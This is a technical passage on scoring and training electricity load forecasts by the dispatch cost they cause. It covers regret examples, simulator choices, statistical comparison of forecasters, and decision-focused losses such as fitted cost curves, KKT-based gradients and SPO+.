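| Forecast (MW) | Slow plant | Planned cost (dollars) | Operating cost (dollars) | Regret (dollars) |
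|---|---|---|---|---|
| 610 | off | 13,500 | 27,000 | 8,500 |
| 700 | on | 18,500 | 18,500 | 0 |
| 790 | on | 21,650 | 18,500 | 0 |
| 880 | on | 24,800 | 18,500 | 0 |

With a forecast of 610 MW, starting the slow plant for the last 10 MW looks wasteful, so the operator plans to use the fast plant. On the day, the base plant produces 600 MW for $12,000 and the fast plant produces 100 MW for $15,000. With either of the high forecasts, the slow plant is on, and the operator turns it down to its minimum of 100 MW. The base plant then costs $12,000, and the slow plant costs $3,500 to run and $3,000 to start, the same as with a perfect forecast. The 880 MW forecast therefore has no regret, even though its error is twice that of the 610 MW forecast.

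The operator switches the slow plant on when that looks cheaper at the forecast load *L*. Between 600 and 700 MW, the two options cost

$$\text{off: } 12{,}000 + 150(L-600), \qquad \text{on: } 3{,}000 + 3{,}500 + 20(L-100)$$

The two plans have equal day-ahead costs at a forecast of about 635 MW. A forecast of 634 MW leaves the plant off and one of 635 MW switches it on, and that one-megawatt difference changes the eventual cost by $8,500. Anywhere else between 610 and 880 MW, adding a megawatt to the forecast has no effect. The day-ahead costs of the two plans differ by less than $100, so the operator can't tell from the day-ahead result that the choice matters.

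An evaluator who stopped after step 1 would rank these forecasts badly, because the forecast of 610 MW has the lowest planned cost. In *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems*, Xu and Teng (2026) describe a more careful shortcut, which they call counterfactual. It squares the gap between the planned cost under the forecast and the planned cost under actual load. The gap here is $5,000 for the forecast of 610 MW, $3,150 for 790 MW and $6,300 for 880 MW, so the shortcut would rank 880 MW last. It reduced the time for each pass through Xu and Teng's training data from about ten minutes to under two, but it is a poor substitute for redispatch when calculating a final score.

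The result also depends on how much the operator saves by turning a plant down. Suppose cancelling a MWh from the slow plant saves only $25 of its $35 cost, perhaps because its owner has already paid for some of the fuel. The regret is then $900 for the 790 MW forecast and $1,800 for the 880 MW forecast.

### Choosing the simulator

The simplest simulators, such as Manoharan's, replace the redispatch problem with fixed prices for shortage and surplus. This is quick, but a given shortfall then costs the same whether or not cheap plants have spare capacity. If the evaluator has data on individual plants, solving the redispatch problem is worth the effort.

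The next choice is which units may still start on the day. Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth keep the whole day-ahead commitment, and so does *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), which sheds load whenever the committed units cannot meet demand. This is easy to program but penalizes low forecasts heavily. In the one-hour example, a forecast of 590 MW commits only the base plant. If the fast plant can start on the day, the operating cost is $27,000. If it cannot, 100 MWh goes unserved, and at $10,000 per MWh the cost exceeds $1 million.

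*Checkpoint-Aware Coordination of LLM Training Loads for Power Grid Flexibility* (2026), which schedules when data centres draw power, keeps the commitment of slow units fixed but lets fast gas turbines start again. Under this rule, one of its plans saved $10,240 on a sunny day. When every plan had to use the same commitment, that plan needed more power than the system could supply. An evaluator should therefore base the commitment rule on the actual plants' start-up times and state which rule was used.

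#### One bus or a full network

A one-bus model treats all plants and customers as if they were at a single point. It needs only a forecast of total load, solves quickly, and is reasonable if transmission lines are rarely full. A network model balances each location separately and limits the flow on each line. These limits can change the result greatly. In the two-generator example from Morales and colleagues, limiting the line from the inflexible generator to 30 MW raised the saving from correcting the forecast from 0.40% to 29.98%. Their day-ahead problem ignored the line, so schedules based on the uncorrected forecast often included output that could not reach customers, and the operator had to pay to cancel it. They expected a smaller saving if the day-ahead problem had included the line.

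The network model also needs a forecast for every location. Zhang and colleagues divided total load among the points of a 30-bus test network in fixed proportions. This makes the errors at all points move together, so the score does not reflect how well a forecaster predicts where load will be high.

#### Linear, quadratic or integer

A linear model gives each plant a constant cost per MWh, while in a quadratic model the cost of one more MWh rises smoothly with output. Both solve quickly and reliably, but neither can represent a plant that must be either on or off. An integer model can, though it takes much longer to solve.

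In the one-hour example, suppose a linear model lets the slow plant be partly on, with its start-up cost and output limits scaled down in proportion. A forecast of 610 MW then switches on one thirtieth of the plant. The jump at 635 MW disappears, and between 600 and 700 MW each extra megawatt in the forecast saves $105. The regrets for 610, 790 and 880 MW become $9,450, $900 and $1,800, so the two over-forecasts, which cost nothing in the integer model, now have a cost.

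Training has to solve the dispatch problem thousands of times, so researchers simplify it. All nine earlier studies in Xu and Teng's table used at most 14 buses or no network. Xu and Teng's own quadratic model has 118 buses and 24 linked hours, with 10,584 variables in the redispatch problem. Scoring needs only two solutions per forecaster per day, or 730 for a year, so an evaluator can usually use a more detailed model. Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth trained some of their forecasts on a relaxed model but tested all of them on one with on-off decisions.

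An integer solver normally stops once it is within a set tolerance of the lowest cost. This tolerance should be far below the differences the evaluator hopes to measure. In Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth's one-year test, the daily cost was about $1.8 million, and their best combination of two forecasts saved $9,464 a day over a plain average. A tolerance of 0.5% of the daily cost would be $9,000, nearly as large as the saving. Linear models can have several schedules that tie for the lowest planned cost but differ in how easily the operator can correct them, so the evaluator also needs a fixed rule for choosing among them.

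#### One hour or a linked day

Scoring each hour separately is enough if the plants can reach any output within the hour and the system has no storage. Otherwise the hours need to be scored together, because ramp limits, minimum up and down times, and batteries make one hour's decisions affect the next.

When hours are linked, the score depends on how much the operator knows during redispatch. If the simulator solves all 24 hours at once with actual load, the operator in effect knows the evening's load in the morning, which makes correction too easy and understates regret. Solving one hour at a time has the opposite effect. *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026) found that an hourly dispatcher could not raise output ahead of a steep rise in demand, and used a window of the next four hours instead. Four hours worked better than six because the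 method assumes that the units now running will stay on throughout the window. A rolling window should use the short-term forecast the operator would have had at that hour.

#### The state at midnight

Each day begins with some units running and some batteries charged. In the one-hour example, if the slow plant is already running at midnight, it needs no new start, so the operator keeps it on at any forecast above about 612 MW, rather than the 635 MW that would justify starting it. A forecast of 620 MW therefore leads to different decisions depending on whether the plant was already running.

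An evaluator can run the whole year as one sequence, so that each day starts from the system state that the forecaster's own earlier forecasts led to. This gives the closest estimate of what the operator would pay, and it includes costs that a mistake causes the next morning. Alternatively, the evaluator can reset every forecaster to the same state each midnight. The days can then run in parallel, and each day's difference in cost comes only from that day's forecasts, but the score omits any effect those forecasts would have on later days.

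Letting forecasters start with different plant states without carrying those states over is worse than either carrying them over or giving every forecaster the same start, because one forecaster may have lower costs only because its plants were already on. In Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth's model, start-up costs count only from the second hour, so a plant that runs from the first hour has no start-up cost. The same problem applies to the energy stored in batteries. Zhang and colleagues found that forecast errors cost little between hours 7 and 12 and much more between hours 15 and 19, partly because the batteries still had plenty of energy early in the day.

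The end of the day can distort the schedule too. A model that stops at midnight assigns no value to energy left in a battery or to a plant kept on for the next morning. A common fix is to schedule 36 or 48 hours and keep only the first 24.

#### Penalty prices

Suppose the forecast in the one-hour example is 610 MW but load turns out to be 850 MW. The base and fast plants supply 800 MW, leaving 50 MWh unserved. The regret is $18,250 plus 50 times the value of lost load. At $1,000 per MWh, this is about $68,000, or eight times the regret at a load of 700 MW. At $25,000 per MWh, the value Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth use, it is almost $1.3 million, or 149 times the regret at 700 MW. The higher the value of lost load, the more the comparison depends on a few hours of shortage rather than on ordinary commitment mistakes.

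The best source for this price is the operator's or regulator's own planning value. The evaluator should report unserved MWh separately, since the choice of penalty can change which forecaster scores best. When the operator curtails wind, other plants burn more fuel, and the operating cost already includes that fuel. A further penalty for curtailment, such as the $50 per MWh in Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth's model, makes sense only if the operator pays compensation or has another reason to avoid curtailment.

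### Which forecasts to compare

A new forecast needs to be compared with at least four others, all run through the same simulator. The simplest is persistence, which repeats the load from the same hour one day or one week earlier. A forecaster that cannot achieve a lower dispatch cost than persistence has no operational value. Repeating the load from a week earlier is usually better because it matches weekdays with weekdays. Wind has no weekly pattern, so for net load the evaluator should build separate persistence forecasts for load and renewable output.

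Comparing a new forecast with the operator's own shows whether switching would help in practice. The evaluator has to find out whether the archived version of the operator's forecast includes manual adjustments like those made in California. If staff would have raised the raw forecast before using it, the raw version is too easy to beat. Missing data can instead make the baseline too strong. Morales and colleagues found no day-ahead hydropower forecasts for Europe, so they used actual hydropower output, which removed one source of error.

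The third baseline is an accuracy-trained forecast with a tuned shift. It is needed because a decision-focused forecast may save money only by being higher on average. To tune the shift, the evaluator runs the closed loop on separate validation data with, say, 0, 25, 50 and 75 MW added to every forecast, and keeps the shift with the lowest cost. In the one-hour example, adding 25 MW to the 610 MW forecast switches on the slow plant and removes all the regret. If costs differ greatly by hour or load level, the baseline should have several shifts. A new forecasting model is hard to justify if it can't beat two straight-line corrections. In their European model, Morales and colleagues saved 2.83% with one straight-line correction of the operators' forecasts, 4.29% with two corrections for different levels of net load, and 4.75% with seven.

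The last forecast to score is the perfect one, which shows how much better forecasts could save. If the tuned baseline has a regret of only 0.3% of operating cost, better forecasts can save at most that much under the existing scheduling rules, except where regret is negative. If the operator buys forecasts from several suppliers, the comparison should also include their plain average.

### Comparing costs on the same days

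*Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) recommends at least a year of test data, taken from the end of the dataset, with separate validation data for tuning. The same rules suit dispatch costs, which vary with the season. Zhang and colleagues follow this pattern, training on 2004 to 2006 and testing on 2007. Morales and colleagues drew training and test points at random within short windows. Neighbouring hours can then fall on both sides of the split, which makes the test easier than one on a later year.

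The evaluator should compare forecasters by their difference in cost on each day:

$$d_i = J_{A,i} - J_{B,i}$$

A hot day is expensive whichever forecast the operator uses, and subtracting one forecast's cost from the other's each day removes that shared variation. Suppose the standard deviation is $200,000 for daily costs but only $10,000 for the daily differences. Over 365 independent days, the standard error of the average difference is about $500. That error would have been nearly $15,000 if the evaluator had run the two forecasters on separate sets of days. The evaluator takes one difference per day because the operator schedules all 24 hours together.

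Successive days are not independent, however. A heat wave or a weakness in the weather forecast can last several days, and a carried-over commitment links one day's cost to the next. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) compares weather forecasts over 731 days. The daily scores of two forecasts differed on only 32 days, and the correlation between one day's difference and the next was 0.34. If the correlation fades steadily with time, 731 days carry about as much information as 360 independent ones, and a method that ignores the correlation gives intervals about 30% too narrow. Daily differences in dispatch cost may follow a similar pattern, since two forecasts that lead to the same commitment often lead to nearly the same cost.

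A block bootstrap allows for this by resampling runs of consecutive days. With a year of daily differences, it works as follows:

1. Choose a block length, for example 14 days.
2. Pick a starting day at random and copy that day's difference and the next 13. If the block runs past the end of the year, continue from the beginning.
3. Add further random blocks until the new series has 365 days, cutting the last block short, and record its average.
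4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is a 95% confidence interval for the difference in daily cost.

If the interval excludes zero, the test period gives reasonable evidence that one forecaster leads to cheaper dispatch. Blocks should be much longer than the time over which days depend on each other, and much shorter than the whole period. The weather study used blocks of 27 days, roughly the square root of 731. *Training on the Future* (2026) cautions that the method misses any correlation beyond the block length, which makes intervals too narrow, so the calculation is worth repeating with longer blocks. *Distributional Holt-Winters* (2026) does this for hourly electricity data, using blocks of one week, then two and four. It also adjusts its significance tests because it makes twelve comparisons, as an evaluator who tests many forecasters should.

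The Diebold–Mariano test is a common alternative. It divides the average difference by a standard error that allows for correlation over a chosen number of days. *Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) applies it to 730 days and allows for correlation over seven days to cover the weekly pattern. The test assumes that the differences behave the same way throughout the period and that their correlation fades quickly. The bootstrap needs similar assumptions, and neither method can account for a kind of shortage that never occurred in the test period.

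Both methods also treat the trained forecasters as fixed, although training the same model again can change the dispatch cost. When Xu and Teng trained their model with different solvers and settings, the test costs ranged from $1.952 million to $1.963 million, a spread of 0.6%. If a new forecaster saves less than that, the evaluator should train it and the accuracy-trained baseline several times each before concluding that the new one is cheaper.

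## Training on a cost curve fitted to forecast errors

The simulations used to score forecasts can also help to train forecasting models. In the simplest form of decision-focused training, the developer simulates what forecast errors of different sizes cost, fits a curve to the results, and uses that curve instead of squared error as the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The developer solves the dispatch problems before training starts, so training itself need not take much longer than usual.

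Training normally uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Each change depends on the slope of the cost curve at the current error, so a curve with jumps or long flat stretches is hard to train on.

### Curves with two slopes

The simplest cost curve is the pinball loss, which has one slope for shortfalls and another for surpluses. At the earlier prices of $50 per missing MWh and $5 per surplus MWh, training corrects a forecast that is too low ten times as strongly as one that is too high. These corrections balance at the 0.909 quantile found earlier. Unlike a constant shift, this training lets the margin vary with conditions.

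Choosing the slopes takes care because they depend on the day-ahead price as well as the charges for surplus and missing power. *Promoting Load Forecast Sharing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a consumer that buys power a day ahead and owns a battery. Surplus power incurs a penalty of 1.5 times the day-ahead price, and missing power costs twice the day-ahead price. Each surplus MWh therefore costs the consumer 2.5 times the day-ahead price, because it has also paid for the power. Each missing MWh adds only one day-ahead price, because the consumer didn't buy it the day before. A surplus is thus more expensive than a shortfall, and if we ignore the battery, the best forecast is the 0.286 quantile (1/3.5), well below the median.

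Lu, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Effective End-to-End Learning Framework for Economic Dispatch*, derive the general rule. If *γ<sub>u</sub>* is the penalty for a missing MWh, *γ<sub>o</sub>* the penalty for a surplus one, and *C*′(*s*) the cost of scheduling one more MWh at output *s*, the best schedule satisfies

$$F(s^*) = \frac{\gamma_u - C'(s^*)}{\gamma_u+\gamma_o}$$

The best quantile therefore falls as load rises and more expensive plants come into use. The matching loss for a forecast *ŷ* and actual load *y* is

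$$Q(\hat y,y) = C(\hat y)-C(y)+\gamma_u\max(y-\hat y,0)+\gamma_o\max(\hat y-y,0)$$

Lu and colleagues find *C* without random samples. They solve the dispatch problem at a few levels of total output and use the marginal costs there to find where the curve bends. On a four-bus network, training on *Q* lowered regret by about 5% and took about as long as accuracy-based training.

On a 39-bus network, regret fell by 8.24% while the forecast error rose by 72.85%. The assumed prices partly explain the rise in error. The plants cost between $30 and $48 per MWh, and the penalties were $50 for a shortage and $2 for a surplus, so without line limits the best quantile is between 0.04 and 0.38. These low quantiles depend on the assumption that the operator recovers none of the cost of surplus output. If turning a plant down saved fuel, the best forecast would be higher.

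Developers used asymmetric losses well before this. According to Zhang and colleagues, Kebriaei, Araabi and Rahimi-Kian trained a neural network in 2011 on a monetary loss with jumps. Because gradient descent can't handle jumps, they used a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets of parameters and recombines the best. In *Improving economic values of day-ahead load forecasts to real-time power system operations*, Wang and Wu (2017) based their penalties on the simulated cost of unit commitment and combined several forecasting methods, weighting each by its effect on that cost. Their penalty function also required a genetic algorithm. Zhang and colleagues criticise it for averaging the error over 24 hours, which discards the timing of the errors.

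### A curve for each hour

Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each hour and made the curves smooth enough for gradient descent. They used a 30-bus test network with six generators, three batteries and 21 loads. Starting from a typical day's load, they drew 10,000 simulated forecasts for each hour, spread evenly from 10% below to 10% above the actual load. The even spread provides enough points at every size of error and isn't meant to resemble real forecasts.

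For each simulated forecast, they solved a day-ahead dispatch problem and then a redispatch problem, and recorded the excess cost (the regret as a percentage of the perfect-forecast cost). The model has ramp and line limits but no on-off decisions, so the curves leave out start-up costs. They also leave out the value of lost load, because the model's balancing capacity exceeds the largest hourly error.

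They drew a smooth line through the points for each hour and approximated it with straight segments, using more breakpoints where the line bends most. The slope is undefined at the corners between segments, so they replaced each corner with a short parabola. Let *ε* be the percentage error, *ε<sub>k</sub>* the position of a corner, *L<sub>k</sub>* the cost there, and *a<sub>k</sub>* and *a*<sub>*k*+1</sub> the slopes before and after it. Within a distance *δ* of the corner, the loss is

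$$L(\varepsilon) = \frac{a_{k+1}-a_k}{4\delta}(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_k)^2+\frac{a_{k+1}+a_k}{2}(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_k)+\frac{\delta(a_{k+1}-a_k)}{4}+L_k$$

The parabola meets both segments without a jump, and its slope changes steadily from *a<sub>k</sub>* to *a*<sub>*k*+1</sub>. However, smoothing can bias the forecast slightly. With slopes of −50 and 5 dollars per megawatt and a *δ* of 10 MW, the loss is lowest at an over-forecast of about 8 MW instead of at zero error. The developer should therefore keep *δ* well below the size of a typical error.

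Zhang and colleagues trained a linear regression and a neural network on each of four losses. The two-slope loss had its own slopes for each hour, while the daily curve pooled the simulated costs from all 24 hours. In the test year, the daily averages were:

| Training loss | Neural network: excess cost (%) | Neural network: MAPE (%) | Neural network: forecasts too high (%) | Linear regression: excess cost (%) | Linear regression: MAPE (%) |
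|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 22.27 | 5.36 | 51.5 | 24.04 | 5.77 |
| Two slopes for each hour | 21.89 | 5.75 | 58.4 | 23.57 | 6.04 |
| One curve for the whole day | 21.64 | 5.68 | 54.2 | 23.31 | 5.94 |
| One curve for each hour | 19.21 | 5.49 | 54.3 | 21.59 | 5.89 |

Training on hourly curves lowered the neural network's excess cost by 13.7%, even though its MAPE rose slightly. The regression's excess cost fell by 10.2%, which made it lower than that of the more accurate neural network trained on squared error. The single daily curve reduced excess cost by only about 3%. It overstated the cost of under-forecasts at hour 8 and understated it at hour 19.

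Accuracy still mattered. Cost and error rose and fell together across the hours of the day under every loss, though the system was also less flexible in the expensive hours, which could also have raised costs. But replacing the regression with the more accurate neural network, while keeping the same loss, lowered excess cost by 7% to 11%.

Some of the gain may come simply from forecasting higher. Testing a squared-error forecast with a tuned shift would show how much, but Zhang and colleagues didn't do this. The two-slope loss, which acts much like a separate shift for each hour, produced the most over-forecasts but saved less than 2%, so upward bias probably explains only a small part of the 13.7% gain.

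The 13.7% reduction also applies only to the excess cost; the whole operating cost fell by roughly 2.5%. A large power system may save even less, because an average forecast error of about 5% raised costs by 22% on this network, far more than Hobbs's results would suggest.

A later test had mixed results. *Bridging AI and Energy Forecasting* (Wang, Von Krannichfeldt and colleagues, 2023) combined a cost curve from a similar 30-bus simulation with squared error and used this loss to train three neural networks on load from a Chinese city. Compared with each network's ordinary loss, the combined loss lowered the cost measure from 0.098 to 0.094 for one network and from 0.109 to 0.106 for another, but raised it from 0.093 to 0.095 for the third. The third network with its ordinary loss had the lowest cost, which shows that choosing a better network can matter as much as changing the loss. The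 curve didn't represent the city's own power plants, so the test is weak evidence of what a curve fitted to the local system would achieve.

### Penalising under-forecasts without a dispatch model

A developer without a dispatch model can still measure and penalise under-forecasts. Hong and Lee use the under-prediction rate, which is the share of hours when load exceeds the forecast, and the reserve needed to cover 99.5% of under-forecast errors. An under-forecast of 1 MW raises the rate as much as one of 1,000 MW. Raising every forecast improves both measures, so Hong and Lee also report the average bias and the over-prediction rate. The bias is the more useful check because the two rates add up to 100%, so the over-prediction rate adds no new information.

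They tried to prevent inflated forecasts by adding a penalty to their multi-quantile loss whenever the median forecast was too high on average or too often. In the severe case described earlier, this cut the bias from 1,862 to 456 MW and MAPE from 10.1% to 5.0%. The reserve requirement rose only from 13.8% to 15.2% of the forecast. But the penalty increased the bias in two of the four models, in one of them from 480 to 2,027 MW, so a developer who uses such a penalty has to check that it reduced the bias.

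None of these measures gives the cost of an error. To estimate that cost, Hong and Lee compared California's real-time and day-ahead prices in 2025. They took the average amount by which real-time prices exceeded day-ahead prices and divided it by the average amount by which they fell below them. The ratio was between 0.71 and 0.78, which implies a quantile of 0.41 to 0.44.

Hong and Lee take this as evidence that market prices omit part of the cost of unreliability. They set a floor at the median and let the operator multiply the ratio by a reliability premium. The premium would have to be about 13 to reach the 0.909 quantile from the earlier example. At that level, the operator's choice of premium affects the forecast far more than the market data do.

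### What a one-hour curve leaves out

A curve for 7 p.m. assigns the same cost to a 3% error on every day of the year. Zhang and colleagues point out that the cost of such an error varies with the state of the system, yet they fitted their curves to one typical day. A developer could fit separate curves for each season and load level, but this would take more simulations. The simulations also need to include large enough errors. If the neural network's errors were roughly normal, a MAPE of 5.4% would put about one hour in seven outside the simulated range of ±10%. The curve would then have to be extrapolated for the errors that are likely to cost the most.

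A one-hour curve based on total load also doesn't account for where an error occurs or how errors in different hours interact. *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting*, for example, calculates its penalty separately for each hour and leaves out storage. Suppose a battery can cover 60 MWh of shortfall over two hours, and any further shortfall costs $100 per MWh. Each hour's load forecast is equally likely to be 50 MW too low or 50 MW too high, and a surplus costs nothing. If both forecasts are too low, the shortfall is 100 MWh, and the operator pays $4,000 for the 40 MWh the battery can't cover. In every other case, the battery covers any shortfall.

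If the two errors are independent, both hours are short on one day in four, and the average cost is $1,000 a day. If the errors always have the same sign, both hours are short on half of all days, and the average cost is $2,000 a day. Each hour's errors have the same distribution in both cases, so any loss that adds up separate hourly costs gives the same average score in both. Curves fitted to independent simulated errors would understate the cost of real errors that persist from one hour to the next.

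Ramp limits cause a similar problem. Lu and colleagues leave them out and note that including them would require a single cost function that depends on the output in every hour. Even with ten possible outputs per hour, a day has 10<sup>24</sup> combinations, far too many to simulate.

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization*, offer a compromise. For each training example, they sample predictions near the true values, calculate the cost of the resulting decisions, and fit a simple loss to those costs. One version, applied to the errors *e* in a day's 24 hours, is

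$$L(e)=\sum_{i=1}^{24}\sum_{j=1}^{24}H_{ij}\,e_i e_j$$

The terms with *i* = *j* weight the squared error in each hour, and the other terms represent interactions between hours. Errors in the same direction are more expensive when *H<sub>ij</sub>* is positive, as in the battery example, and errors in opposite directions are more expensive when it is negative, as when they distort a ramp. Another version uses different weights for overpredictions and underpredictions. Each training day has its own weights, so the loss can also reflect the state of the system that day.

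This loss needs many more simulations. With 32 samples a day over three years of training data, the developer would have to simulate the schedule and its correction about 35,000 times. Shah and colleagues achieved better decisions than accuracy-based training in all three of their resource-allocation problems, none of which involved a power system. But *Locally Convex Global Loss Network for Decision-Focused Learning* (2024) tested losses of this kind on an inventory problem, and several had high regret with 32 samples. More samples generally reduced the regret of fitted losses, but simulating them uses up some of the time saved by solving the dispatch problems in advance.

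## Training through the dispatch optimisation

A cost curve fitted in advance cannot easily represent ramp limits, batteries or full transmission lines, because their effect depends on many hours and locations at once. The alternative is to solve the dispatch problem for each training day and calculate how its cost would change if the forecast changed. This calculation needs the derivative of the optimal schedule with respect to the forecast, but an optimiser returns only the schedule.

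### From cost back to the forecast

Let *θ* be the forecaster's parameters, *ŷ* its forecast, *z\** the schedule that the optimiser chooses from that forecast, and *J* the operating cost. Gradient descent needs the effect of *θ* on *J*, which the chain rule splits into three factors:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial z^*}\cdot\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial \hat y}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial \theta}$$

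The first factor is the change in cost when the schedule changes by a megawatt. The last comes from the same calculation that trains any neural network. Li and colleagues identify the middle factor, the response of the schedule to the forecast, as the hard one. A developer could measure it by raising each forecast value in turn by one megawatt and solving the problem again each time. But Xu and Teng's forecaster predicts 99 loads and the output of 20 wind and solar plants in each of 24 hours, so this would take 2,856 extra solutions for every training day.

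A cheaper way uses the conditions that any optimal schedule satisfies. Suppose the dispatch problem has quadratic costs and linear limits:

$$\min_z\; \tfrac12 z^\top P z + q^\top z \quad \text{subject to} \quad Az = b(\hat y),\quad Gz \le h(\hat y)$$

*P* and *q* contain the plants' costs. The equalities balance supply and load, and the inequalities are the limits on plants, ramps and lines. A load forecast affects only the right-hand sides, *b* and *h*. The cheapest schedule satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions:

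$$Pz + q + A^\top\nu + G^\top\lambda = 0,\quad Az = b,\quad Gz \le h,\quad \lambda \ge 0,\quad \lambda_j (Gz-h)_j = 0 \text{ for every limit } j$$

The multipliers *ν* and *λ* are prices. Each one measures how much the lowest cost changes when the matching right-hand side changes by one unit. Under the last condition, a limit can have a price above zero only if it binds, meaning that the schedule is exactly at the limit.

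After a small change in the forecast, the new schedule must satisfy the same conditions. As long as the same limits bind, differentiating the conditions gives a set of linear equations, in which *G<sub>B</sub>* and *h<sub>B</sub>* contain only the binding limits:

$$\begin{pmatrix} P & A^\top & G_B^\top\\ A & 0 & 0\\ G_B & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} dz\\ d\nu\\ d\lambda_B\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0\\ db\\ dh_B\end{pmatrix}$$

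The solution *dz* is the change in the schedule. Gradient descent needs only the product of the first two factors in the chain rule. Solving one linear system per dispatch problem gives this product, however many values the forecast contains.

#### A one-hour case by hand

Suppose a slow plant's first MWh costs $20 and a fast plant's costs $30. In both plants, the cost of one more MWh rises by $0.10 for each MW of output. The slow plant must follow its day-ahead schedule, and the fast plant covers the rest of the load on the day at its ordinary cost. The forecast load is 500 MW and the actual load is 540 MW.

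If no limit binds, the cheapest plan gives both plants the same marginal cost *π*:

$$20 + 0.10\,p_1 = \pi,\qquad 30 + 0.10\,p_2 = \pi,\qquad p_1 + p_2 = \hat y$$

The solution is 300 MW from the slow plant and 200 MW from the fast one, at a marginal cost of $50. Differentiating the three equations gives

$$0.10\,dp_1 = d\pi,\qquad 0.10\,dp_2 = d\pi,\qquad dp_1 + dp_2 = d\hat y$$

Each plant therefore takes half of any extra megawatt in the forecast, so the middle factor for the slow plant is 0.5. On the day, the fast plant has to produce 240 MW, and its marginal cost rises to $54. One more megawatt from the slow plant would have cost $50 and saved $54, so the first factor is −4. The product of these two factors is −2, so raising the forecast by one megawatt would have saved $2. The earlier regret formula with these slopes has the same derivative, 0.05 times the error of −40 MW.

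If the forecaster is linear, *ŷ* = *α* + *β* × temperature, and the temperature is 30 degrees, the last factor is 1 for *α* and 30 for *β*. The gradient is therefore −2 for *α* and −60 for *β*. Both are negative, so gradient descent raises both parameters.

When a plant reaches its output limit, the gradient can be zero even if the forecast error raises costs. Suppose the slow plant can produce at most 300 MW, the forecast is 600 MW and actual load is 400 MW. The slow plant is scheduled to produce 300 MW, although 250 MW would have been best, and the mistake costs $250. Lowering the forecast by one megawatt would leave the schedule unchanged, so the gradient is zero and training gets no correction from this hour, even though the forecast is 200 MW too high. Starting from a forecaster trained for accuracy, as Xu and Teng do, helps because its errors are less likely to be this large.

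Differentiating through the dispatch also lets costs in one hour affect the forecast for another. Suppose the slow plant's ramp limit binds between 5 and 6 p.m., so its scheduled outputs in the two hours must move together. If no other limit binds, an extra megawatt in the 6 p.m. forecast raises the plant's scheduled output by a quarter of a megawatt in each hour. Training can therefore raise the 6 p.m. forecast in response to a shortage at 5 p.m., which it could not do with a separate cost curve for each hour.

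### Load in the constraints, prices in the objective

Many dispatch models are linear programs. Li and colleagues warn that the solution of a linear program stays at one corner of the set of feasible schedules and then jumps to another, so its derivative is zero or undefined. This holds for price forecasts. The problem is usually less serious for load forecasts, because a change in the load forecast moves the corner itself.

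FERC's three-plant example shows the difference. At a load of 825 MW, plant A is at its limit and plant B supplies the other 225 MW. If the load forecast rises by one megawatt, B's scheduled output also rises by one megawatt, so the derivative of B's output with respect to the load forecast is 1. If instead the load is known and the operator has to forecast B's price, raising that forecast from $100 to $149 doesn't change the schedule. Once the forecast passes plant C's price of $150, C's scheduled output jumps from zero to 150 MW and B's drops to 75 MW.

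Some load forecasts still cause problems. At exactly 600 MW, plant B would meet an increase in load, but plant A would reduce its output if load fell, so the derivative depends on the direction of the change. If two plants have the same cost, the optimiser can split output between them in any way. Xu and Teng describe another problem when a solar forecast is zero. The upper and lower limits on curtailment are then both zero, so both bind, and the derivative may not be unique. Li and colleagues list several remedies, including adding a small smoothing term to the objective and averaging over random perturbations.

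Xu and Teng's tests on random linear programs support the distinction between load and prices. They compared gradients from their software with those from an older package, CvxpyLayers. Gradients with respect to the constraints' right-hand sides, where load enters, had nearly the same direction with every solver that found a solution. For gradients with respect to the objective, where prices enter, the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions) fell as low as 0.46. Xu and Teng attribute the disagreement to programs with several optimal solutions. Adding a small quadratic term raised the similarity to at least 0.93.

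#### The "smart predict, then optimize" loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, developed a loss for problems with uncertain prices. They assume that the decision *w* comes from a known, fixed set *S* and that its cost is *c*<sup>⊤</sup>*w*, where the prices *c* are uncertain. If *w\**(*ĉ*) is the best decision at the predicted prices, the "smart predict, then optimize" (SPO) loss is the regret:

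$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - \min_{w\in S} c^\top w$$

Dispatch cost is linear in prices, so the expected cost of a decision depends only on the mean price. A forecaster that predicted this mean correctly in all conditions would lead to the best decisions. The mean is not enough for load, because the cheapest schedule may be a quantile of the load distribution.

The SPO formula also gives the wrong answer when applied directly to load, because the set of feasible schedules depends on load. A forecast that is too low leads to a schedule that looks cheap because it doesn't serve all the load, so its regret would be negative. Only the redispatch problem can supply the cost of the shortfall. Dias Garcia and colleagues contrast the SPO method, which is restricted to uncertain objectives, with their own, which handles uncertain right-hand sides. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*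 (2026) still defines the loss in terms of predicted costs.

The SPO loss is hard to train on even for prices, because it is flat between jumps. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore replace it with a convex upper bound, called SPO+:

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c,c) = \max_{w\in S}\,(c-2\hat c)^\top w + 2\hat c^\top w^*(c) - \min_{w\in S} c^\top w$$

Training can use the subgradient 2[*w\**(*c*) − *w\**(2*ĉ* − *c*)], a substitute for the derivative that works even where the loss has a corner. Computing it requires solving the original problem but not differentiating the optimiser.

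Suppose the operator needs 100 MWh from either of two plants, whose prices turn out to be $50 and $60 per MWh. The predicted prices were $58 and $55, so the operator chooses the second plant and pays $1,000 more than necessary. The SPO loss is $1,000 for any prediction that makes the second plant look cheaper, so its gradient there is zero and gradient descent can't improve the prediction. The SPO+ loss is $1,600, and its subgradient is 200 for the first price and −200 for the second. Gradient descent therefore lowers the first predicted price and raises the second. It stops once the first is at least $5 below the second, which is half the true gap of $10.

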